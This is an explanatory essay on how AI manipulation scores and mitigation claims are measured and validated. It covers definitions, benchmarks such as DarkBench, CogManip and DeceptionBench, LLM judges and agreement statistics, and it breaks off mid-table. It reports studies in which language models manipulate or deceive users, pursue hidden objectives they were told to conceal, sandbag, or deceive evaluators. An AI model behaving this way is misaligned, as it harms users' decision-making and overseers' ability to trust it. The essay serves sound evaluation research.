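# What Must Be in Place Before Anyone Can Claim an AI System's Manipulation Score or Mitigation

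## What a manipulation score is and what rests on it

People now discuss their money, health and politics with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Academics, independent testers and the companies that build the models have begun to measure how often these conversations involve manipulation, meaning influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. They publish manipulation scores, which are rates ("model X manipulates in Y% of responses"), and mitigation claims, which report reductions ("our change cut manipulation by Z%").

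The rate is only the share of model X's responses to a particular set of prompts that a person or, more often, another language model labelled as manipulative under some definition. For example, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reported that 48% of responses across 14 models contained a "dark pattern", the designers' term for a trick that steers users against their own intentions. The 660 prompts were adversarial, built to draw out such responses, so 48% is not an estimate of how often people meet dark patterns in everyday use. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

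A mitigation claim needs more evidence than a score does. It requires two measurements made in the same way, a gap between them too large for chance, and grounds for thinking that the change caused the gap. The wording can also hide the size of the effect, since a fall from 10% of responses to 5% can be reported as a 50% cut or a cut of five percentage points. And the reduction may be in the effect on people's beliefs, rather than in the share of responses that contain a trick. For example, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model instructed to argue for it or against it. Telling the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its power to promote belief in the theory.

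### Manipulation and its neighbours

Much of the measurement work uses definitions from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people who worked at Google DeepMind. The paper divides influence into coercion, exploitation (taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances) and persuasion, and divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Both kinds of persuasion are likely to lead a person to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour. A rationally persuasive output does so with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way likely to damage the person's decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar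 and colleagues, 2026) keeps this scheme and adds that nudging, like coercion, is related to manipulation but distinct from it.

The differences are easiest to see in a single setting. Suppose a chatbot on an investment platform is discussing with a user whether she should move her savings from a steady fund to a riskier one.

| Form of influence | How it works | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
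| Rational persuasion | Offers facts and reasons that the person can examine | Sets out ten years of gains, losses and fees for both funds, and argues that someone who will not need the money for 20 years can bear the risk |
| Manipulation | Exploits a bias or an emotion, or misrepresents information, so that the person reasons less well | Tells the user, who has mentioned her children, that a parent who cared about them would have moved the money already |
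| Deception (a special case of manipulation) | Deliberately causes a false belief | States that the riskier fund has never had a losing year, when it has had three |
| Coercion | Restricts the person's choice by force or threat | Threatens to freeze her account unless she moves the money |
| Nudging | Rearranges the options and leaves all of them open | Opens the transfer form with the riskier fund already ticked |

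Real responses are harder to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. A chatbot could put the ten-year figures and the remark about the children in one paragraph, and a judge with only two labels would have to pick one. The boundary of nudging is also unclear, since the same researchers list default settings among the mechanisms of AI persuasion, alongside anchoring and decoy options.

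Philosophers disagree about what cases of manipulation have in common. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) describes the view that manipulation bypasses reason, and an influential version of it that defines manipulation as hidden influence. Noggle objects that people usually notice nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. Other theorists treat manipulation as trickery that plants a faulty belief, emotion or reason. This fits guilt trips, which induce more guilt than the situation warrants, but it doesn't easily fit nagging or emotional blackmail. Treating manipulation as pressure fits those two, though most proponents of this view claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions exists, and sees a continuum with no clear boundary. The definition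 a tester uses affects which cases get counted. A tester who looks only for false statements will miss the remark about the children, and one who looks only for hidden influence may miss it too.

Intent is another difficulty. Akbulut and colleagues refer to deliberately circumventing a person's capacity to reason, but it is not obvious that a language model does anything deliberately. Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that one could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that machines manipulate, or say that they do so in a looser sense. Michael Klenk proposes defining manipulation by a lack of concern for whether the influence gives the person real reasons. The output definition from El-Sayed and colleagues avoids the question because it concerns how a text works and what it is likely to do. It is probably the most workable definition for scoring, since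 a transcript gives at best indirect evidence of intent or concern.

### Process and outcome, propensity and efficacy

Suppose the user sees through the remark about her children and leaves her savings where they are. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, the chatbot has still harmed her, because it tried to bypass her judgement. They call this process harm. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from successful influence, such as her loss if she moves the money and the riskier fund collapses. Either can occur without the other. For example, sound arguments might persuade someone to adopt a healthier diet, which might then turn into an eating disorder. That would be an outcome harm without a process harm.

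Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, but not every philosopher agrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen counts many of the small tactics that ease social life as manipulation and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Inferring that a model did harm because it used a manipulative tactic therefore requires a moral premise, and measuring how often the tactic occurs cannot establish it.

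Researchers measure the two harms by separate proxies. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative cues (recognisable tactics such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency) under stated conditions. Akbulut and colleagues compute it as the number of responses with at least one cue from a list of eight, divided by all responses. Efficacy is how far contact with the model changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group. Akbulut and colleagues call their version "persuasive efficacy" because good arguments, as well as bad ones, may change a user's mind. An efficacy figure therefore does not show manipulation by itself, and neither does a choice that looks foolish from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry ends by warning that observers can be too quick to suspect manipulation when people make choices the observers would not.

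The two measures can also diverge. Akbulut and colleagues ran a study with 10,101 participants. In its public policy conversations, they found a manipulative cue in 8.8% of responses when the model only had a hidden goal, and in 30.3% when they told it to use such cues. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced.

### Three instruments

The cheapest way to measure manipulation is a fixed-prompt benchmark, which gives every model the same written prompts. Kran and colleagues described six categories of dark pattern, wrote example prompts for each, and used language models to generate more. They collected one response per prompt from each of 14 models and gave the resulting 9,240 responses to three LLM judges (language models prompted to label the output of other models). The judges found dark patterns in 30% of responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the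 lowest rate, and in 61% from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, the highest. Rates differed even more between categories, with 79% for "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it) and 13% for sycophancy. Anyone can repeat the test on a new model, but each exchange ends after one response, so the score doesn't measure pressure that builds up over a conversation.

Testers can simulate a conversation without recruiting anybody by having a second language model play the user. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 scenarios. Each scenario gives the simulated user a personality and some psychological weaknesses, and gives the tested model an objective that the user cannot see. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four turns. It also rated each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, with access to the tested model's written reasoning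 as well as its replies. The maximum total is 150, and four of the 13 tested models averaged above 30. This total measures intensity, so it cannot be compared with a percentage of responses.

Yue and colleagues also report that the simulated user's resistance fell as manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of about −0.89. GPT-4o played that user, so the correlation does not show efficacy on people, who may or may not give way in the same conversations. Simulation may also affect propensity. Akbulut and colleagues found higher cue rates in synthetic dialogues than in conversations with human participants, probably because the two kinds of user behave differently.

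Efficacy in the full sense requires an experiment with people. Researchers randomly assign participants to different conditions, record their beliefs or choices, and compare the groups. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 233 participants, who faced financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. These experiments cost much more than benchmarks, and ethics limit the stakes. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot defensibly inflict real harm, and their own participants chose between invented funds and risked small bonuses. Akbulut and colleagues also consider benchmarks insufficient on their own, because a manipulation attempt succeeds only if a person responds to it. They still include propensity in the evaluation, because the model's behaviour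 is what a developer can reliably record before release.

### Reliability and validity

Any of these numbers can mislead in the same ways as a bathroom scale. If someone steps on a scale three times in a minute and it reads 70, 74 and 67 kilograms, it lacks reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements or different raters give the same answer. A manipulation score is unreliable if it changes when testers rerun the same prompts or when a second judge labels the same responses.

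Now suppose the scale is steady and accurate, and its owner treats her weight as a measure of her fitness. Fitness is a construct, an abstract quality that no instrument measures directly, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports treating a number as a measure of it. Here the evidence is poor, because an athlete and an office worker can both weigh 80 kilograms. She could look for convergent validity, meaning that the number agrees with other measures of fitness, such as a timed run, and for discriminant validity, meaning that it does not simply follow something else, such as height.

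Manipulation is a construct, which testers can't measure directly. A count of appeals to fear is much closer to what Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) calls a criterion, which they can measure directly. Moving from that count to the claim that a model "manipulates" takes further evidence, such as convergence between different measures of manipulation. The early signs of convergence are not encouraging. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ranked six models by manipulation rate in each of six environments. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order in every environment and 0 would mean no relation.

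External validity is how far a result holds outside the setting that produced it. The scale may be right on bathroom tiles and several kilograms out on carpet. Similarly, a manipulation score may not hold in another country, on another topic, or for a lonely user in the third month of daily conversations. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's results with the caveat that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

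Validity depends on the claim as much as on the test. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) advises policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The same data might support the claim "model X appealed to fear in 9% of its replies to these 500 prompts" without supporting the claim "model X is manipulative".

### Who relies on the scores, and what a claim must pass

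Developers already use these measurements. King writes that Google DeepMind tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, for harmful manipulation as part of its safety framework. Regulators have a reason to want them, since the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices. The scores may also matter to buyers and investors, as Stanford HAI warns that benchmark claims of all kinds increasingly influence where money goes and which models are used in critical systems.

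Anyone who publishes a score or a mitigation claim for such readers has several things to do first:

1. Define manipulation closely enough that two people would label the same response alike.
2. Check the judge, whether human or machine, against careful human labels, with borderline cases among them.
3. Find out whether the score agrees across tasks that are supposed to measure the same thing.
4. Measure effects on people against a control group.
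5. Repeat the measurement, and share the prompts, responses and labels so that others can repeat it.
6. Report the model version, the instructions it received, the test conditions and the uncertainty.
7. For a mitigation claim, compare the model with and without the change under the same conditions, and check that the change has not merely taught the model to avoid the cues on the judge's list.

A pure propensity score does not need the fourth step unless someone cites the score as evidence of influence over people.

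## Defining manipulation so that it can be scored

Two testers can agree that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning and still label the chatbot's remark about the user's children differently. One may see a guilt trip, and the other a clumsy reminder of something the user cares about. A general definition doesn't resolve the disagreement because it doesn't specify what testers should look for in the text.

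*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers can take the missing steps from the social sciences, where researchers have measured contested ideas such as democracy and ideology for over fifty years. It adapts a framework from Adcock and Collier (2001) that separates four levels. These levels might apply to manipulation on the investment platform as follows.

| Level | What it contains | Invented example |
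|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the word | Hidden influence, trickery, pressure, guilt trips, nagging |
| Systematised concept | An explicit definition, with observable signs and a rule for combining them | A reply is manipulative if it contains an appeal to guilt, an invented deadline or a false statement about a fund, or leaves out a fee |
| Measurement instrument | The procedures that produce the numbers | Instructions and worked examples for the judge, and a script that counts its labels |
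| Measurements | The numbers | 45 of 500 replies, or 9% |

Unlike a dictionary definition, the entry at the second level names indicators, which are observable signs in a reply, and states how they combine into a score. Wallach and colleagues call the step from the first level to the second systematisation, and the step from the second to the third operationalisation. They separate the two steps partly so that more people can debate the definition. A financial adviser, or someone who has left a controlling relationship, could read the list of indicators and point out that it lacks flattery, but would be unlikely to find the same gap in a counting script.

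The separation also helps to locate a fault. Suppose a critic finds dozens of flattering replies among those the judge passed as clean. If the definition omits flattery, the judge followed its instructions and the definition is too narrow. If the judge also passed appeals to guilt, which the definition includes, then the definition is fine on that point and the instrument is faulty.

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. One of their examples is StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping. Both give only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, say, a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one. An LLM judge asked only "is this manipulative?" will similarly apply a definition of its own, which nobody can inspect.

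Wallach and colleagues argue that checking an instrument against labelled data, which researchers sometimes say they already do, covers one narrow kind of validity, and that the labels themselves may never have been properly checked. The source of the prompts also matters, because the 9% estimates how often customers encounter these cues only if the 500 prompts are a random sample of the platform's real conversations.

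### Intent, harm and omission

Anyone who systematises manipulation has to decide whether to require intent, whether to require harm, and whether leaving something out can count.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem of intent with a model that wrongly tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence, it may have learned in training that agreeing with users earns approval, or it may be pursuing a goal that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Because the sentence is the same in each case, the paper defines deception as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, and leaves the process behind it as a separate empirical question. Tests that require evidence of intent usually rely on the model's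 written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

Outcome harm is even harder to establish from a transcript, because the tester never learns what happened to the user's savings. Testers who score text therefore tend to drop harm as a requirement or require only possible harm.

Suppose the chatbot accurately reports ten years of gains but omits the riskier fund's 2% annual fee. Every sentence is true, but the user is still worse placed to decide. Shi and colleagues explain that omission is difficult to test because someone must first specify what the model should have said. This is easy for the fund, since a fair answer must mention the fee, but it is not clear that anyone could specify everything a model should say to a user who asks whether to leave a partner.

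The definition behind a propensity score should probably leave out harm as well as intent, and count an omission only where the test specifies in advance which facts a reply must contain. The score then can't support claims about what the model was trying to do or whether it harmed anyone.

### How existing benchmarks chose

*DeceptionBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) instead defines deception as the intentional generation of misleading outputs to achieve specific objectives. Its 150 scenarios combine 15 types of deception, such as tax evasion and fake qualifications, with ten motives each. The model answers in an assigned role, such as a salesperson deciding whether to conceal a defect, and writes out its thoughts before its response. GPT-4o then labels the thoughts and the response separately as honest or deceptive by comparing them with an ethical reference answer.

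The table sets this design beside DarkBench, from Kran and colleagues, and CogManip, from Yue and colleagues.

| | DarkBench | CogManip | DeceptionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reply once to each of 660 prompts | Pursue a hidden objective for four turns with a simulated user | Answer an open question in a role, with or without a reward or threat, once or under repeated prompting |
| Unit scored | One response | One conversation, with the model's written reasoning | The written reasoning and the response, separately |
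| Scoring rule | Yes or no; share of "yes", averaged over six categories | 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, added up (maximum 150) | Honest or deceptive; share of deceptive outputs |
| Intent | Not required | Required | Required |
| Harm | A potentially misleading or harmful effect is enough | Not required | Not required |
| Omission | Mainly where a summary or rewrite changes the user's meaning | Hiding an aim counts, but no strategy consists simply of leaving out a fact | Can count, because the judge has a reference answer |

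PersuSafety (Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets a different task again, which Yue and colleagues describe as testing unethical persuasion in goal-oriented dialogues, with a focus on deception and emotional manipulation. They list it among several benchmarks that cover strategies incompletely, and CogManip adds tactics such as feigned concessions. They also cite PersuSafety for their definitions of faking authority, false urgency, creating dependency and emotional blackmail. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two benchmarks about a model would be weaker evidence that either measures manipulation.

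DarkBench includes behaviour that many definitions of manipulation would leave out. In one of its example prompts, a lonely user describes a rough day and says they could really use a friend. The judges check whether the reply tries to foster a sense of friendship. A kind reply can therefore count as a dark pattern, though it doesn't obviously bypass anyone's reasoning. The harmful generation category is even further from manipulation. One of its example prompts asks for a persuasive essay in favour of starvation diets, written in the voice of a hypothetical doctor. Writing the essay is dangerous, but it doesn't manipulate the user who asked for it.

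Including harmful generation changes the order of the models. Mistral 7B has an average rate of 59% in DarkBench, and Gemini 1.5 Flash has 53%. Averaging the published rates for only the other five categories lowers Mistral 7B to 53% and raises Gemini 1.5 Flash to 57%. The remark about the children might not be counted at all. Kran and colleagues note that their six categories do not cover "confirmshaming", the practice of shaming people who decline an offer, which may occur in models built to sell subscriptions. They also could not test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots.

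CogManip has a different weakness in its set-up. The tested model receives a hidden objective, a description of the user's vulnerabilities and an order never to mention the objective. Two of the 15 strategies consist largely of hiding an aim. They are "tactical deception", in which a model appears to share the user's goals while pursuing others, and "strategic sandbagging", in which it poses as neutral while steering towards a conclusion. Both are among the three highest-scoring strategies, with averages above 3 out of 10. A model is likely to score points on both merely by obeying the order. Scores rise further because the judge is told not to give a zero lightly and to identify as many strategies per turn as possible. These instructions make the test sensitive to subtle tactics, but a high total is poor evidence of how a model behaves when nobody has given it a hidden aim.

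DeceptionBench is the narrowest of these instruments, since a guilt trip that makes no false claim could pass as honest. Results also depend on the assigned role. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini were about 20 percentage points more deceptive when the role had them act in their own interest than when it had them assist a user. Neither role's rate alone describes how the model behaves without a role.

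### Adding up scores or counting responses

Two testers who agree on every label can still rank two models in opposite orders if they combine the indicators differently. Suppose models A and B each reply to ten users, and a judge scores each reply from 0 to 10 on several strategies.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with any cue | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Content of each such reply | One strategy, scored 1 | Three strategies, scored 6 each |
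| Share of replies with any cue | 80% | 20% |
| Sum of all scores | 8 | 36 |
| Average score per reply | 0.8 | 3.6 |

Model A is four times as manipulative as model B by the count, but model B is more than four times as manipulative as model A by the sum. Both calculations are correct. The count measures how often a user meets a cue of any strength, while the sum mixes frequency with intensity and the number of different strategies.

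A sum also rests on assumptions that a count avoids, namely that ten faint cues equal one extreme one and that a point of flattery equals a point of emotional blackmail. Wallach and colleagues call the fit between a combining rule and the concept behind it structural validity. CogManip's own results cast doubt on that fit, because they don't support equal weights even for a simulated user. Yue and colleagues also compared the score for each strategy with the simulated user's resistance, measured from 0 to 1. One extra point of "feint and bait" (a false concession that distracts from the real aim) went with a fall in resistance of 0.12, and one extra point of obfuscation with a fall of less than 0.005. Strategic sandbagging went with a small rise, although all three strategies add to the total at the same rate.

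When strategies overlap, the same remark can also be counted twice. The remark about the children could score as emotional blackmail and, because it implies that the user is already late, as false urgency. A tester can raise a model's total for the same conversation by splitting one strategy into two.

Counting also has problems, because it treats a faint hint the same as a threat and its results depend heavily on the unit. If each reply independently has a 10% chance of containing a cue, 34% of four-turn conversations will contain at least one. The same model will therefore look much safer if its developer reports the rate per reply rather than per conversation. A tester can avoid most of these problems by publishing a table of each strategy's rate and typical strength, and treating any single total as a summary of it.

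### What deception benchmarks cover

A benchmark can also mislead because of what it doesn't test for. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks that concern deception in a broad sense, including tests of plain factual error. They coded each one by what the model misrepresents, whom it misleads, and which of three mechanisms it uses. For the riskier fund, fabrication would be giving a false figure for its returns, and omission would be leaving out the fee. Pragmatic distortion would be a true statement that misleads through framing or emphasis, such as "this fund has doubled since 2020" when its price was at its lowest in 2020.

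All 50 benchmarks test fabrication, but only 18% test omission. Three cover pragmatic distortion, though not as their main subject. PersuSafety includes unethical persuasion strategies, WOLF has a category for misdirection, and ELEPHANT covers models that affirm a user's framing of a situation without asserting anything false. Claims about the outside world are the subject of 42% of the benchmarks, while few test whether models misrepresent their sources or their own abilities. The target of the deception is the user in 76% of the benchmarks, the evaluator in 16%, and the developer in 6%.

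An earlier version of the review, *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models*, covered 35 benchmarks and found nearly the same thing. Every benchmark tested "commission", its term for fabrication, and none targeted pragmatic distortion. The later version, which adds 15 benchmarks, counts three because it includes any that touch pragmatic distortion, but it still finds none that focuses on it. The central finding therefore held, although both versions come from the same project and so aren't independent confirmation.

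The emphasis on users suits anyone interested in manipulation of the public, but the emphasis on fabrication is a poor fit because a skilled manipulator, human or machine, can do a great deal with true statements. A model might learn to stop inventing facts but still choose them selectively, and its scores on most of these benchmarks would improve. Shi and colleagues suggest that designers of any factual test add two parallel versions, one to check whether the model reports all the relevant facts and another to check whether its framing misleads.

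### Definitions and evidence in 445 benchmarks

Weak definitions are common well beyond manipulation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A search of the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final set. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each article's phenomenon, task, scoring and claims.

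Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about two benchmarks in five therefore had a stated and widely accepted definition. Bean and colleagues note that tests of alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend, often have contested targets such as "harmlessness". The definition of manipulation is similarly contested.

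The reviewers found no evidence of construct validity in 46.6% of the articles, even though simply arguing that the design better captured what users intend could count as evidence. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The other 84% gave readers no formal way to tell whether a difference between two models was larger than chance would produce.

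The review is a limited guide to manipulation scores. When two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The articles also predate the manipulation benchmarks described here. Some newer work does better on these points. CogManip includes an explicit definition and statistical comparisons between models, and DarkBench includes a check of its judges against human labels.

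Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks treat their phenomenon as a composite of several parts. They recommend measuring the parts separately and stating which aspects a definition excludes. A manipulation benchmark could state, for example, "we do not count omissions, or pressure that builds over several conversations", so that readers know a low score does not rule out those forms of manipulation.

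### One turn or many

Researchers disagree about whether a single reply can reveal manipulation at all. Yue and colleagues criticise static prompts because manipulation is something one party does to another over time. A manipulator tries an approach, watches the reaction and adjusts. Each reply may look harmless, even though the series leaves a user doubting her own judgement or unwilling to consult anyone else. A static prompt has no user who can react, so it cannot test how well a model adjusts.

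CogManip offers some support for this view. In its four-turn conversations, obfuscation appeared mostly in the early turns, fabrication and faked authority in the middle, and dependency and emotional blackmail mainly towards the end. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed much of those last two tactics. However, all these conversations involved a hidden objective and a simulated user, so the sequence may not hold for ordinary ones.

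Huang and colleagues compared single-turn and repeated prompting more directly by running the same scenarios both ways. When the prompt offered a reward for deception, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct each gave deceptive responses in about 29% of single-turn tests. Under repeated prompting, the rates were 54% for GPT-4o and 83% for the Qwen model, a large difference that the single-turn tests did not show.

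The size of the increase is harder to interpret, because the repeated condition gives a model several chances to deceive and counts a single deception as a failure. After each honest answer, a second model rewrites the prompt and tries again, until the tested model deceives or the attempts run out. Under threats, the Qwen model's deception rate rose from 41% in a single turn to 87% under repeated prompting. Four independent tries at 41% would produce at least one deceptive answer 88% of the time, even if the conversation had no effect. The same stopping rule applied to GPT-4o, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between the two models, but it could account for much of the rise in each.

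Defenders of fixed prompts can argue that they give testers more control as well as costing less. Kran and colleagues set the temperature, which governs randomness in a model's output, to zero to make their results easier to reproduce. In a free conversation, two models that give different first replies get different responses from the simulated user, so by the third turn they no longer face the same situation. A tester can recover some control by writing both sides of the first three turns in advance and scoring only the fourth reply. But the model then has to continue a conversation it did not conduct, which may affect how it behaves.

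Some manipulation is also complete in a single reply, such as an invented deadline, a false statement about a fund or a summary that reverses its source. A fixed-prompt test for these supports claims such as "the new version invented deadlines in 2% of replies to these prompts, and the old version in 6%". The attempt matters under El-Sayed and colleagues' account of process harm, even if no user is present to be manipulated.

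Fixed prompts therefore support a high manipulation score much better than a low one. One reply is enough to show that a model invents deadlines, but a reply without an invented deadline doesn't show what the model would do on the fourth turn, after the user has said no three times. A developer who wants to claim that a companion chatbot rarely manipulates its users needs multi-turn evidence, because users talk to it for weeks. For a tool that only summarises documents, fixed prompts may be enough.

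## Validating the judge that labels responses

In a test of any length, someone has to decide which replies contain a manipulative cue. Akbulut and colleagues scored public policy conversations in which about 2,400 people each had at least five exchanges with the model. That makes at least 11,900 replies and, with eight cues to check for in each, more than 95,000 yes-or-no decisions. Having people make them all would be slow and expensive, so the researchers used an LLM judge, as most testers do. The score therefore depends on how often the judge is wrong, and in which direction.

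### How a judge is built and checked

The instructions for an LLM judge usually contain a definition of each cue, a few labelled examples, the reply to be labelled and an answer format. Some definitions are easier to apply than others. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to guilt as making people feel that they have done wrong, or that they are behaving badly by failing to act. The chatbot's remark that a caring parent would have moved the money already fits the second half of that definition. An appeal to fear, however, must exaggerate a real danger or invent one. One of the policies in the study was police use of live facial recognition. Suppose the model had told a participant, "you could be arrested for something you didn't do". Such arrests have happened, so the judge would have to decide whether the sentence exaggerates the risk, and two careful people might disagree.

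To check a judge, testers ask people to label a sample of replies and treat those labels as correct. Here is an invented result for 500 replies.

| | People found a cue | People found no cue |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the reply | 40 | 20 |
| Judge passed the reply | 10 | 430 |

Accuracy is the share of replies on which the judge and the people agree, here 470 of 500, or 94%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that contain a cue, 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of replies with a cue that the judge flagged, 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of clean replies that the judge did not flag, 430 of 450, or about 96%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean replies that it did flag, 20 of 450, or about 4%.

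A poor judge can have high accuracy when cues are rare. In this sample, a judge that labeled every reply as free of cues would be 90% accurate.

### Agreement beyond chance

Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of agreement that allows for this problem. It compares the disagreement that testers observe with the disagreement they would expect if they shuffled all the labels at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

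An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. In the example, the judge and the people disagree on 6% of replies, and shuffled labels would disagree on about 19.6%, so alpha is about 0.69. The judge that passes everything disagrees with the people on 10% of replies, and shuffled labels would disagree on 9.5%, so its alpha is about −0.05 despite its 90% accuracy.

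Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites Krippendorff's guidance that alpha should be at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.667 for even tentative ones. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 where a score decides whether a system is released. These thresholds are conventions, and a tester could defend others. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 (47%) reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement to compare with any threshold. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so this percentage is not an estimate for the whole field.

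Judges seem to find manipulation harder to label than more factual matters. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a simulation of AI agents in New York City, used three LLM judges to rate the agents' behaviour. Agreement between the judges (alpha) was 0.648 on how directly an agent pursued its goal, but only 0.204 on how susceptible it was to manipulation. *CONSCIENTIA* explains that an innocent detour and a subtle manipulation attempt can look alike in the record, and treats the susceptibility rating only as a soft indicator.

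An LLM judge can answer a question consistently even when other raters would answer differently, so running it several times does not show whether it is right. Caban had three language models code his 55 papers five times each. When asked which agreement statistic a paper reported, each model gave the same answer on 95% to 100% of repeats, and alpha across the models and Caban was 0.834. Alpha fell to 0.536 on whether the statistic suited the study's design, a question that takes interpretation.

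### Three checks on one judge

Akbulut and colleagues published an unusually detailed validation of their judge. They collected 499 model replies from 271 conversations, some synthetic and some from early versions of their experiments. They obtained 5,401 labels from crowdworkers and more from experts and their own team. They report three checks.

| Check | Replies | Source of the human labels | Result |
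|---|---|---|---|
| Clear examples | Clear positive and negative examples of each cue | Two to five outside academics | Accuracy 0.948, precision 0.928, recall 0.938 |
| Challenge set | Up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, with no obvious negatives | Two people per reply, using written definitions and examples | Accuracy 0.573, precision 0.699 |
| Expert review | A small number of replies from the challenge set | Experts in the field | Alpha of 0.15 between experts and judge, −0.046 between experts and laypeople |

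The first row shows that the judge can recognise textbook cases. The result in the second row is far worse, as expected for a set of mostly borderline cases. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the gap to nuance being hard to automate, since the cues are partly open to interpretation and have no precise linguistic markers. They also conclude that the judge has captured a more stable, if conservative, version of the cues than laypeople have, because experts agreed with it more often than with laypeople (third row).

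A less favourable reading is at least as plausible. An alpha of 0.15 is close to chance and far below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for tentative conclusions. The judge did better than the laypeople, but their alpha of −0.046 was no better than chance. Akbulut and colleagues describe the sample only as small, so the difference between the two scores may also be due to chance. Agreement is bound to be lower on borderline cases than on ordinary replies, so a low alpha here does not mean that the judge mislabels most conversations. But the expert review is too weak to show that the judge follows expert opinion on borderline cases.

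The agreement score of −0.046 between laypeople and experts also casts doubt on the challenge set's own labels. If the two groups agree no better than chance, an accuracy of 0.573 against one group's labels may reflect the labellers' mistakes as well as the judge's. Who should label the responses depends on the claim. Testing whether a model "appeals to guilt, as our definition describes it" requires people trained to apply that definition, while testing whether ordinary users would find the model manipulative requires ordinary users. A tester who finds this much disagreement between the groups should probably revise the definitions before adjusting the judge.

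Another difficulty is that the challenge set contains only replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it includes no cues that the earlier version missed. CogManip, by Yue and colleagues, has a similar problem. They trained 14 annotators, who scored 1,680 conversations from six models, with two annotators per conversation. However, they chose the scenarios by ranking conversations by how many strategies the automated judge had found. This was meant to cover a range of intensities, but it is a poor way to find manipulation that the judge misses.

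### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct its score. The judge's observed rate has two parts, the real cues it caught and the clean replies it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

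true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula for LLM judges. It shows that an imperfect judge inflates low rates and deflates high ones. The judge has many clean replies to flag by mistake when cues are rare, and many cues to miss when they are common.

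Akbulut and colleagues report uncorrected cue rates of 30.3% when the model was instructed to use manipulative cues (explicit steering) and 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. The table corrects both rates, using their recall of 0.938 as the sensitivity and two assumed values for specificity. The study does not report these corrected figures.

| | Explicit steering | Hidden goal only | Gap | Ratio |
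|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 30.3% | 8.8% | 21.5 points | 3.4 |
| Corrected, specificity 0.95 | 28.5% | 4.3% | 24.2 points | 6.7 |
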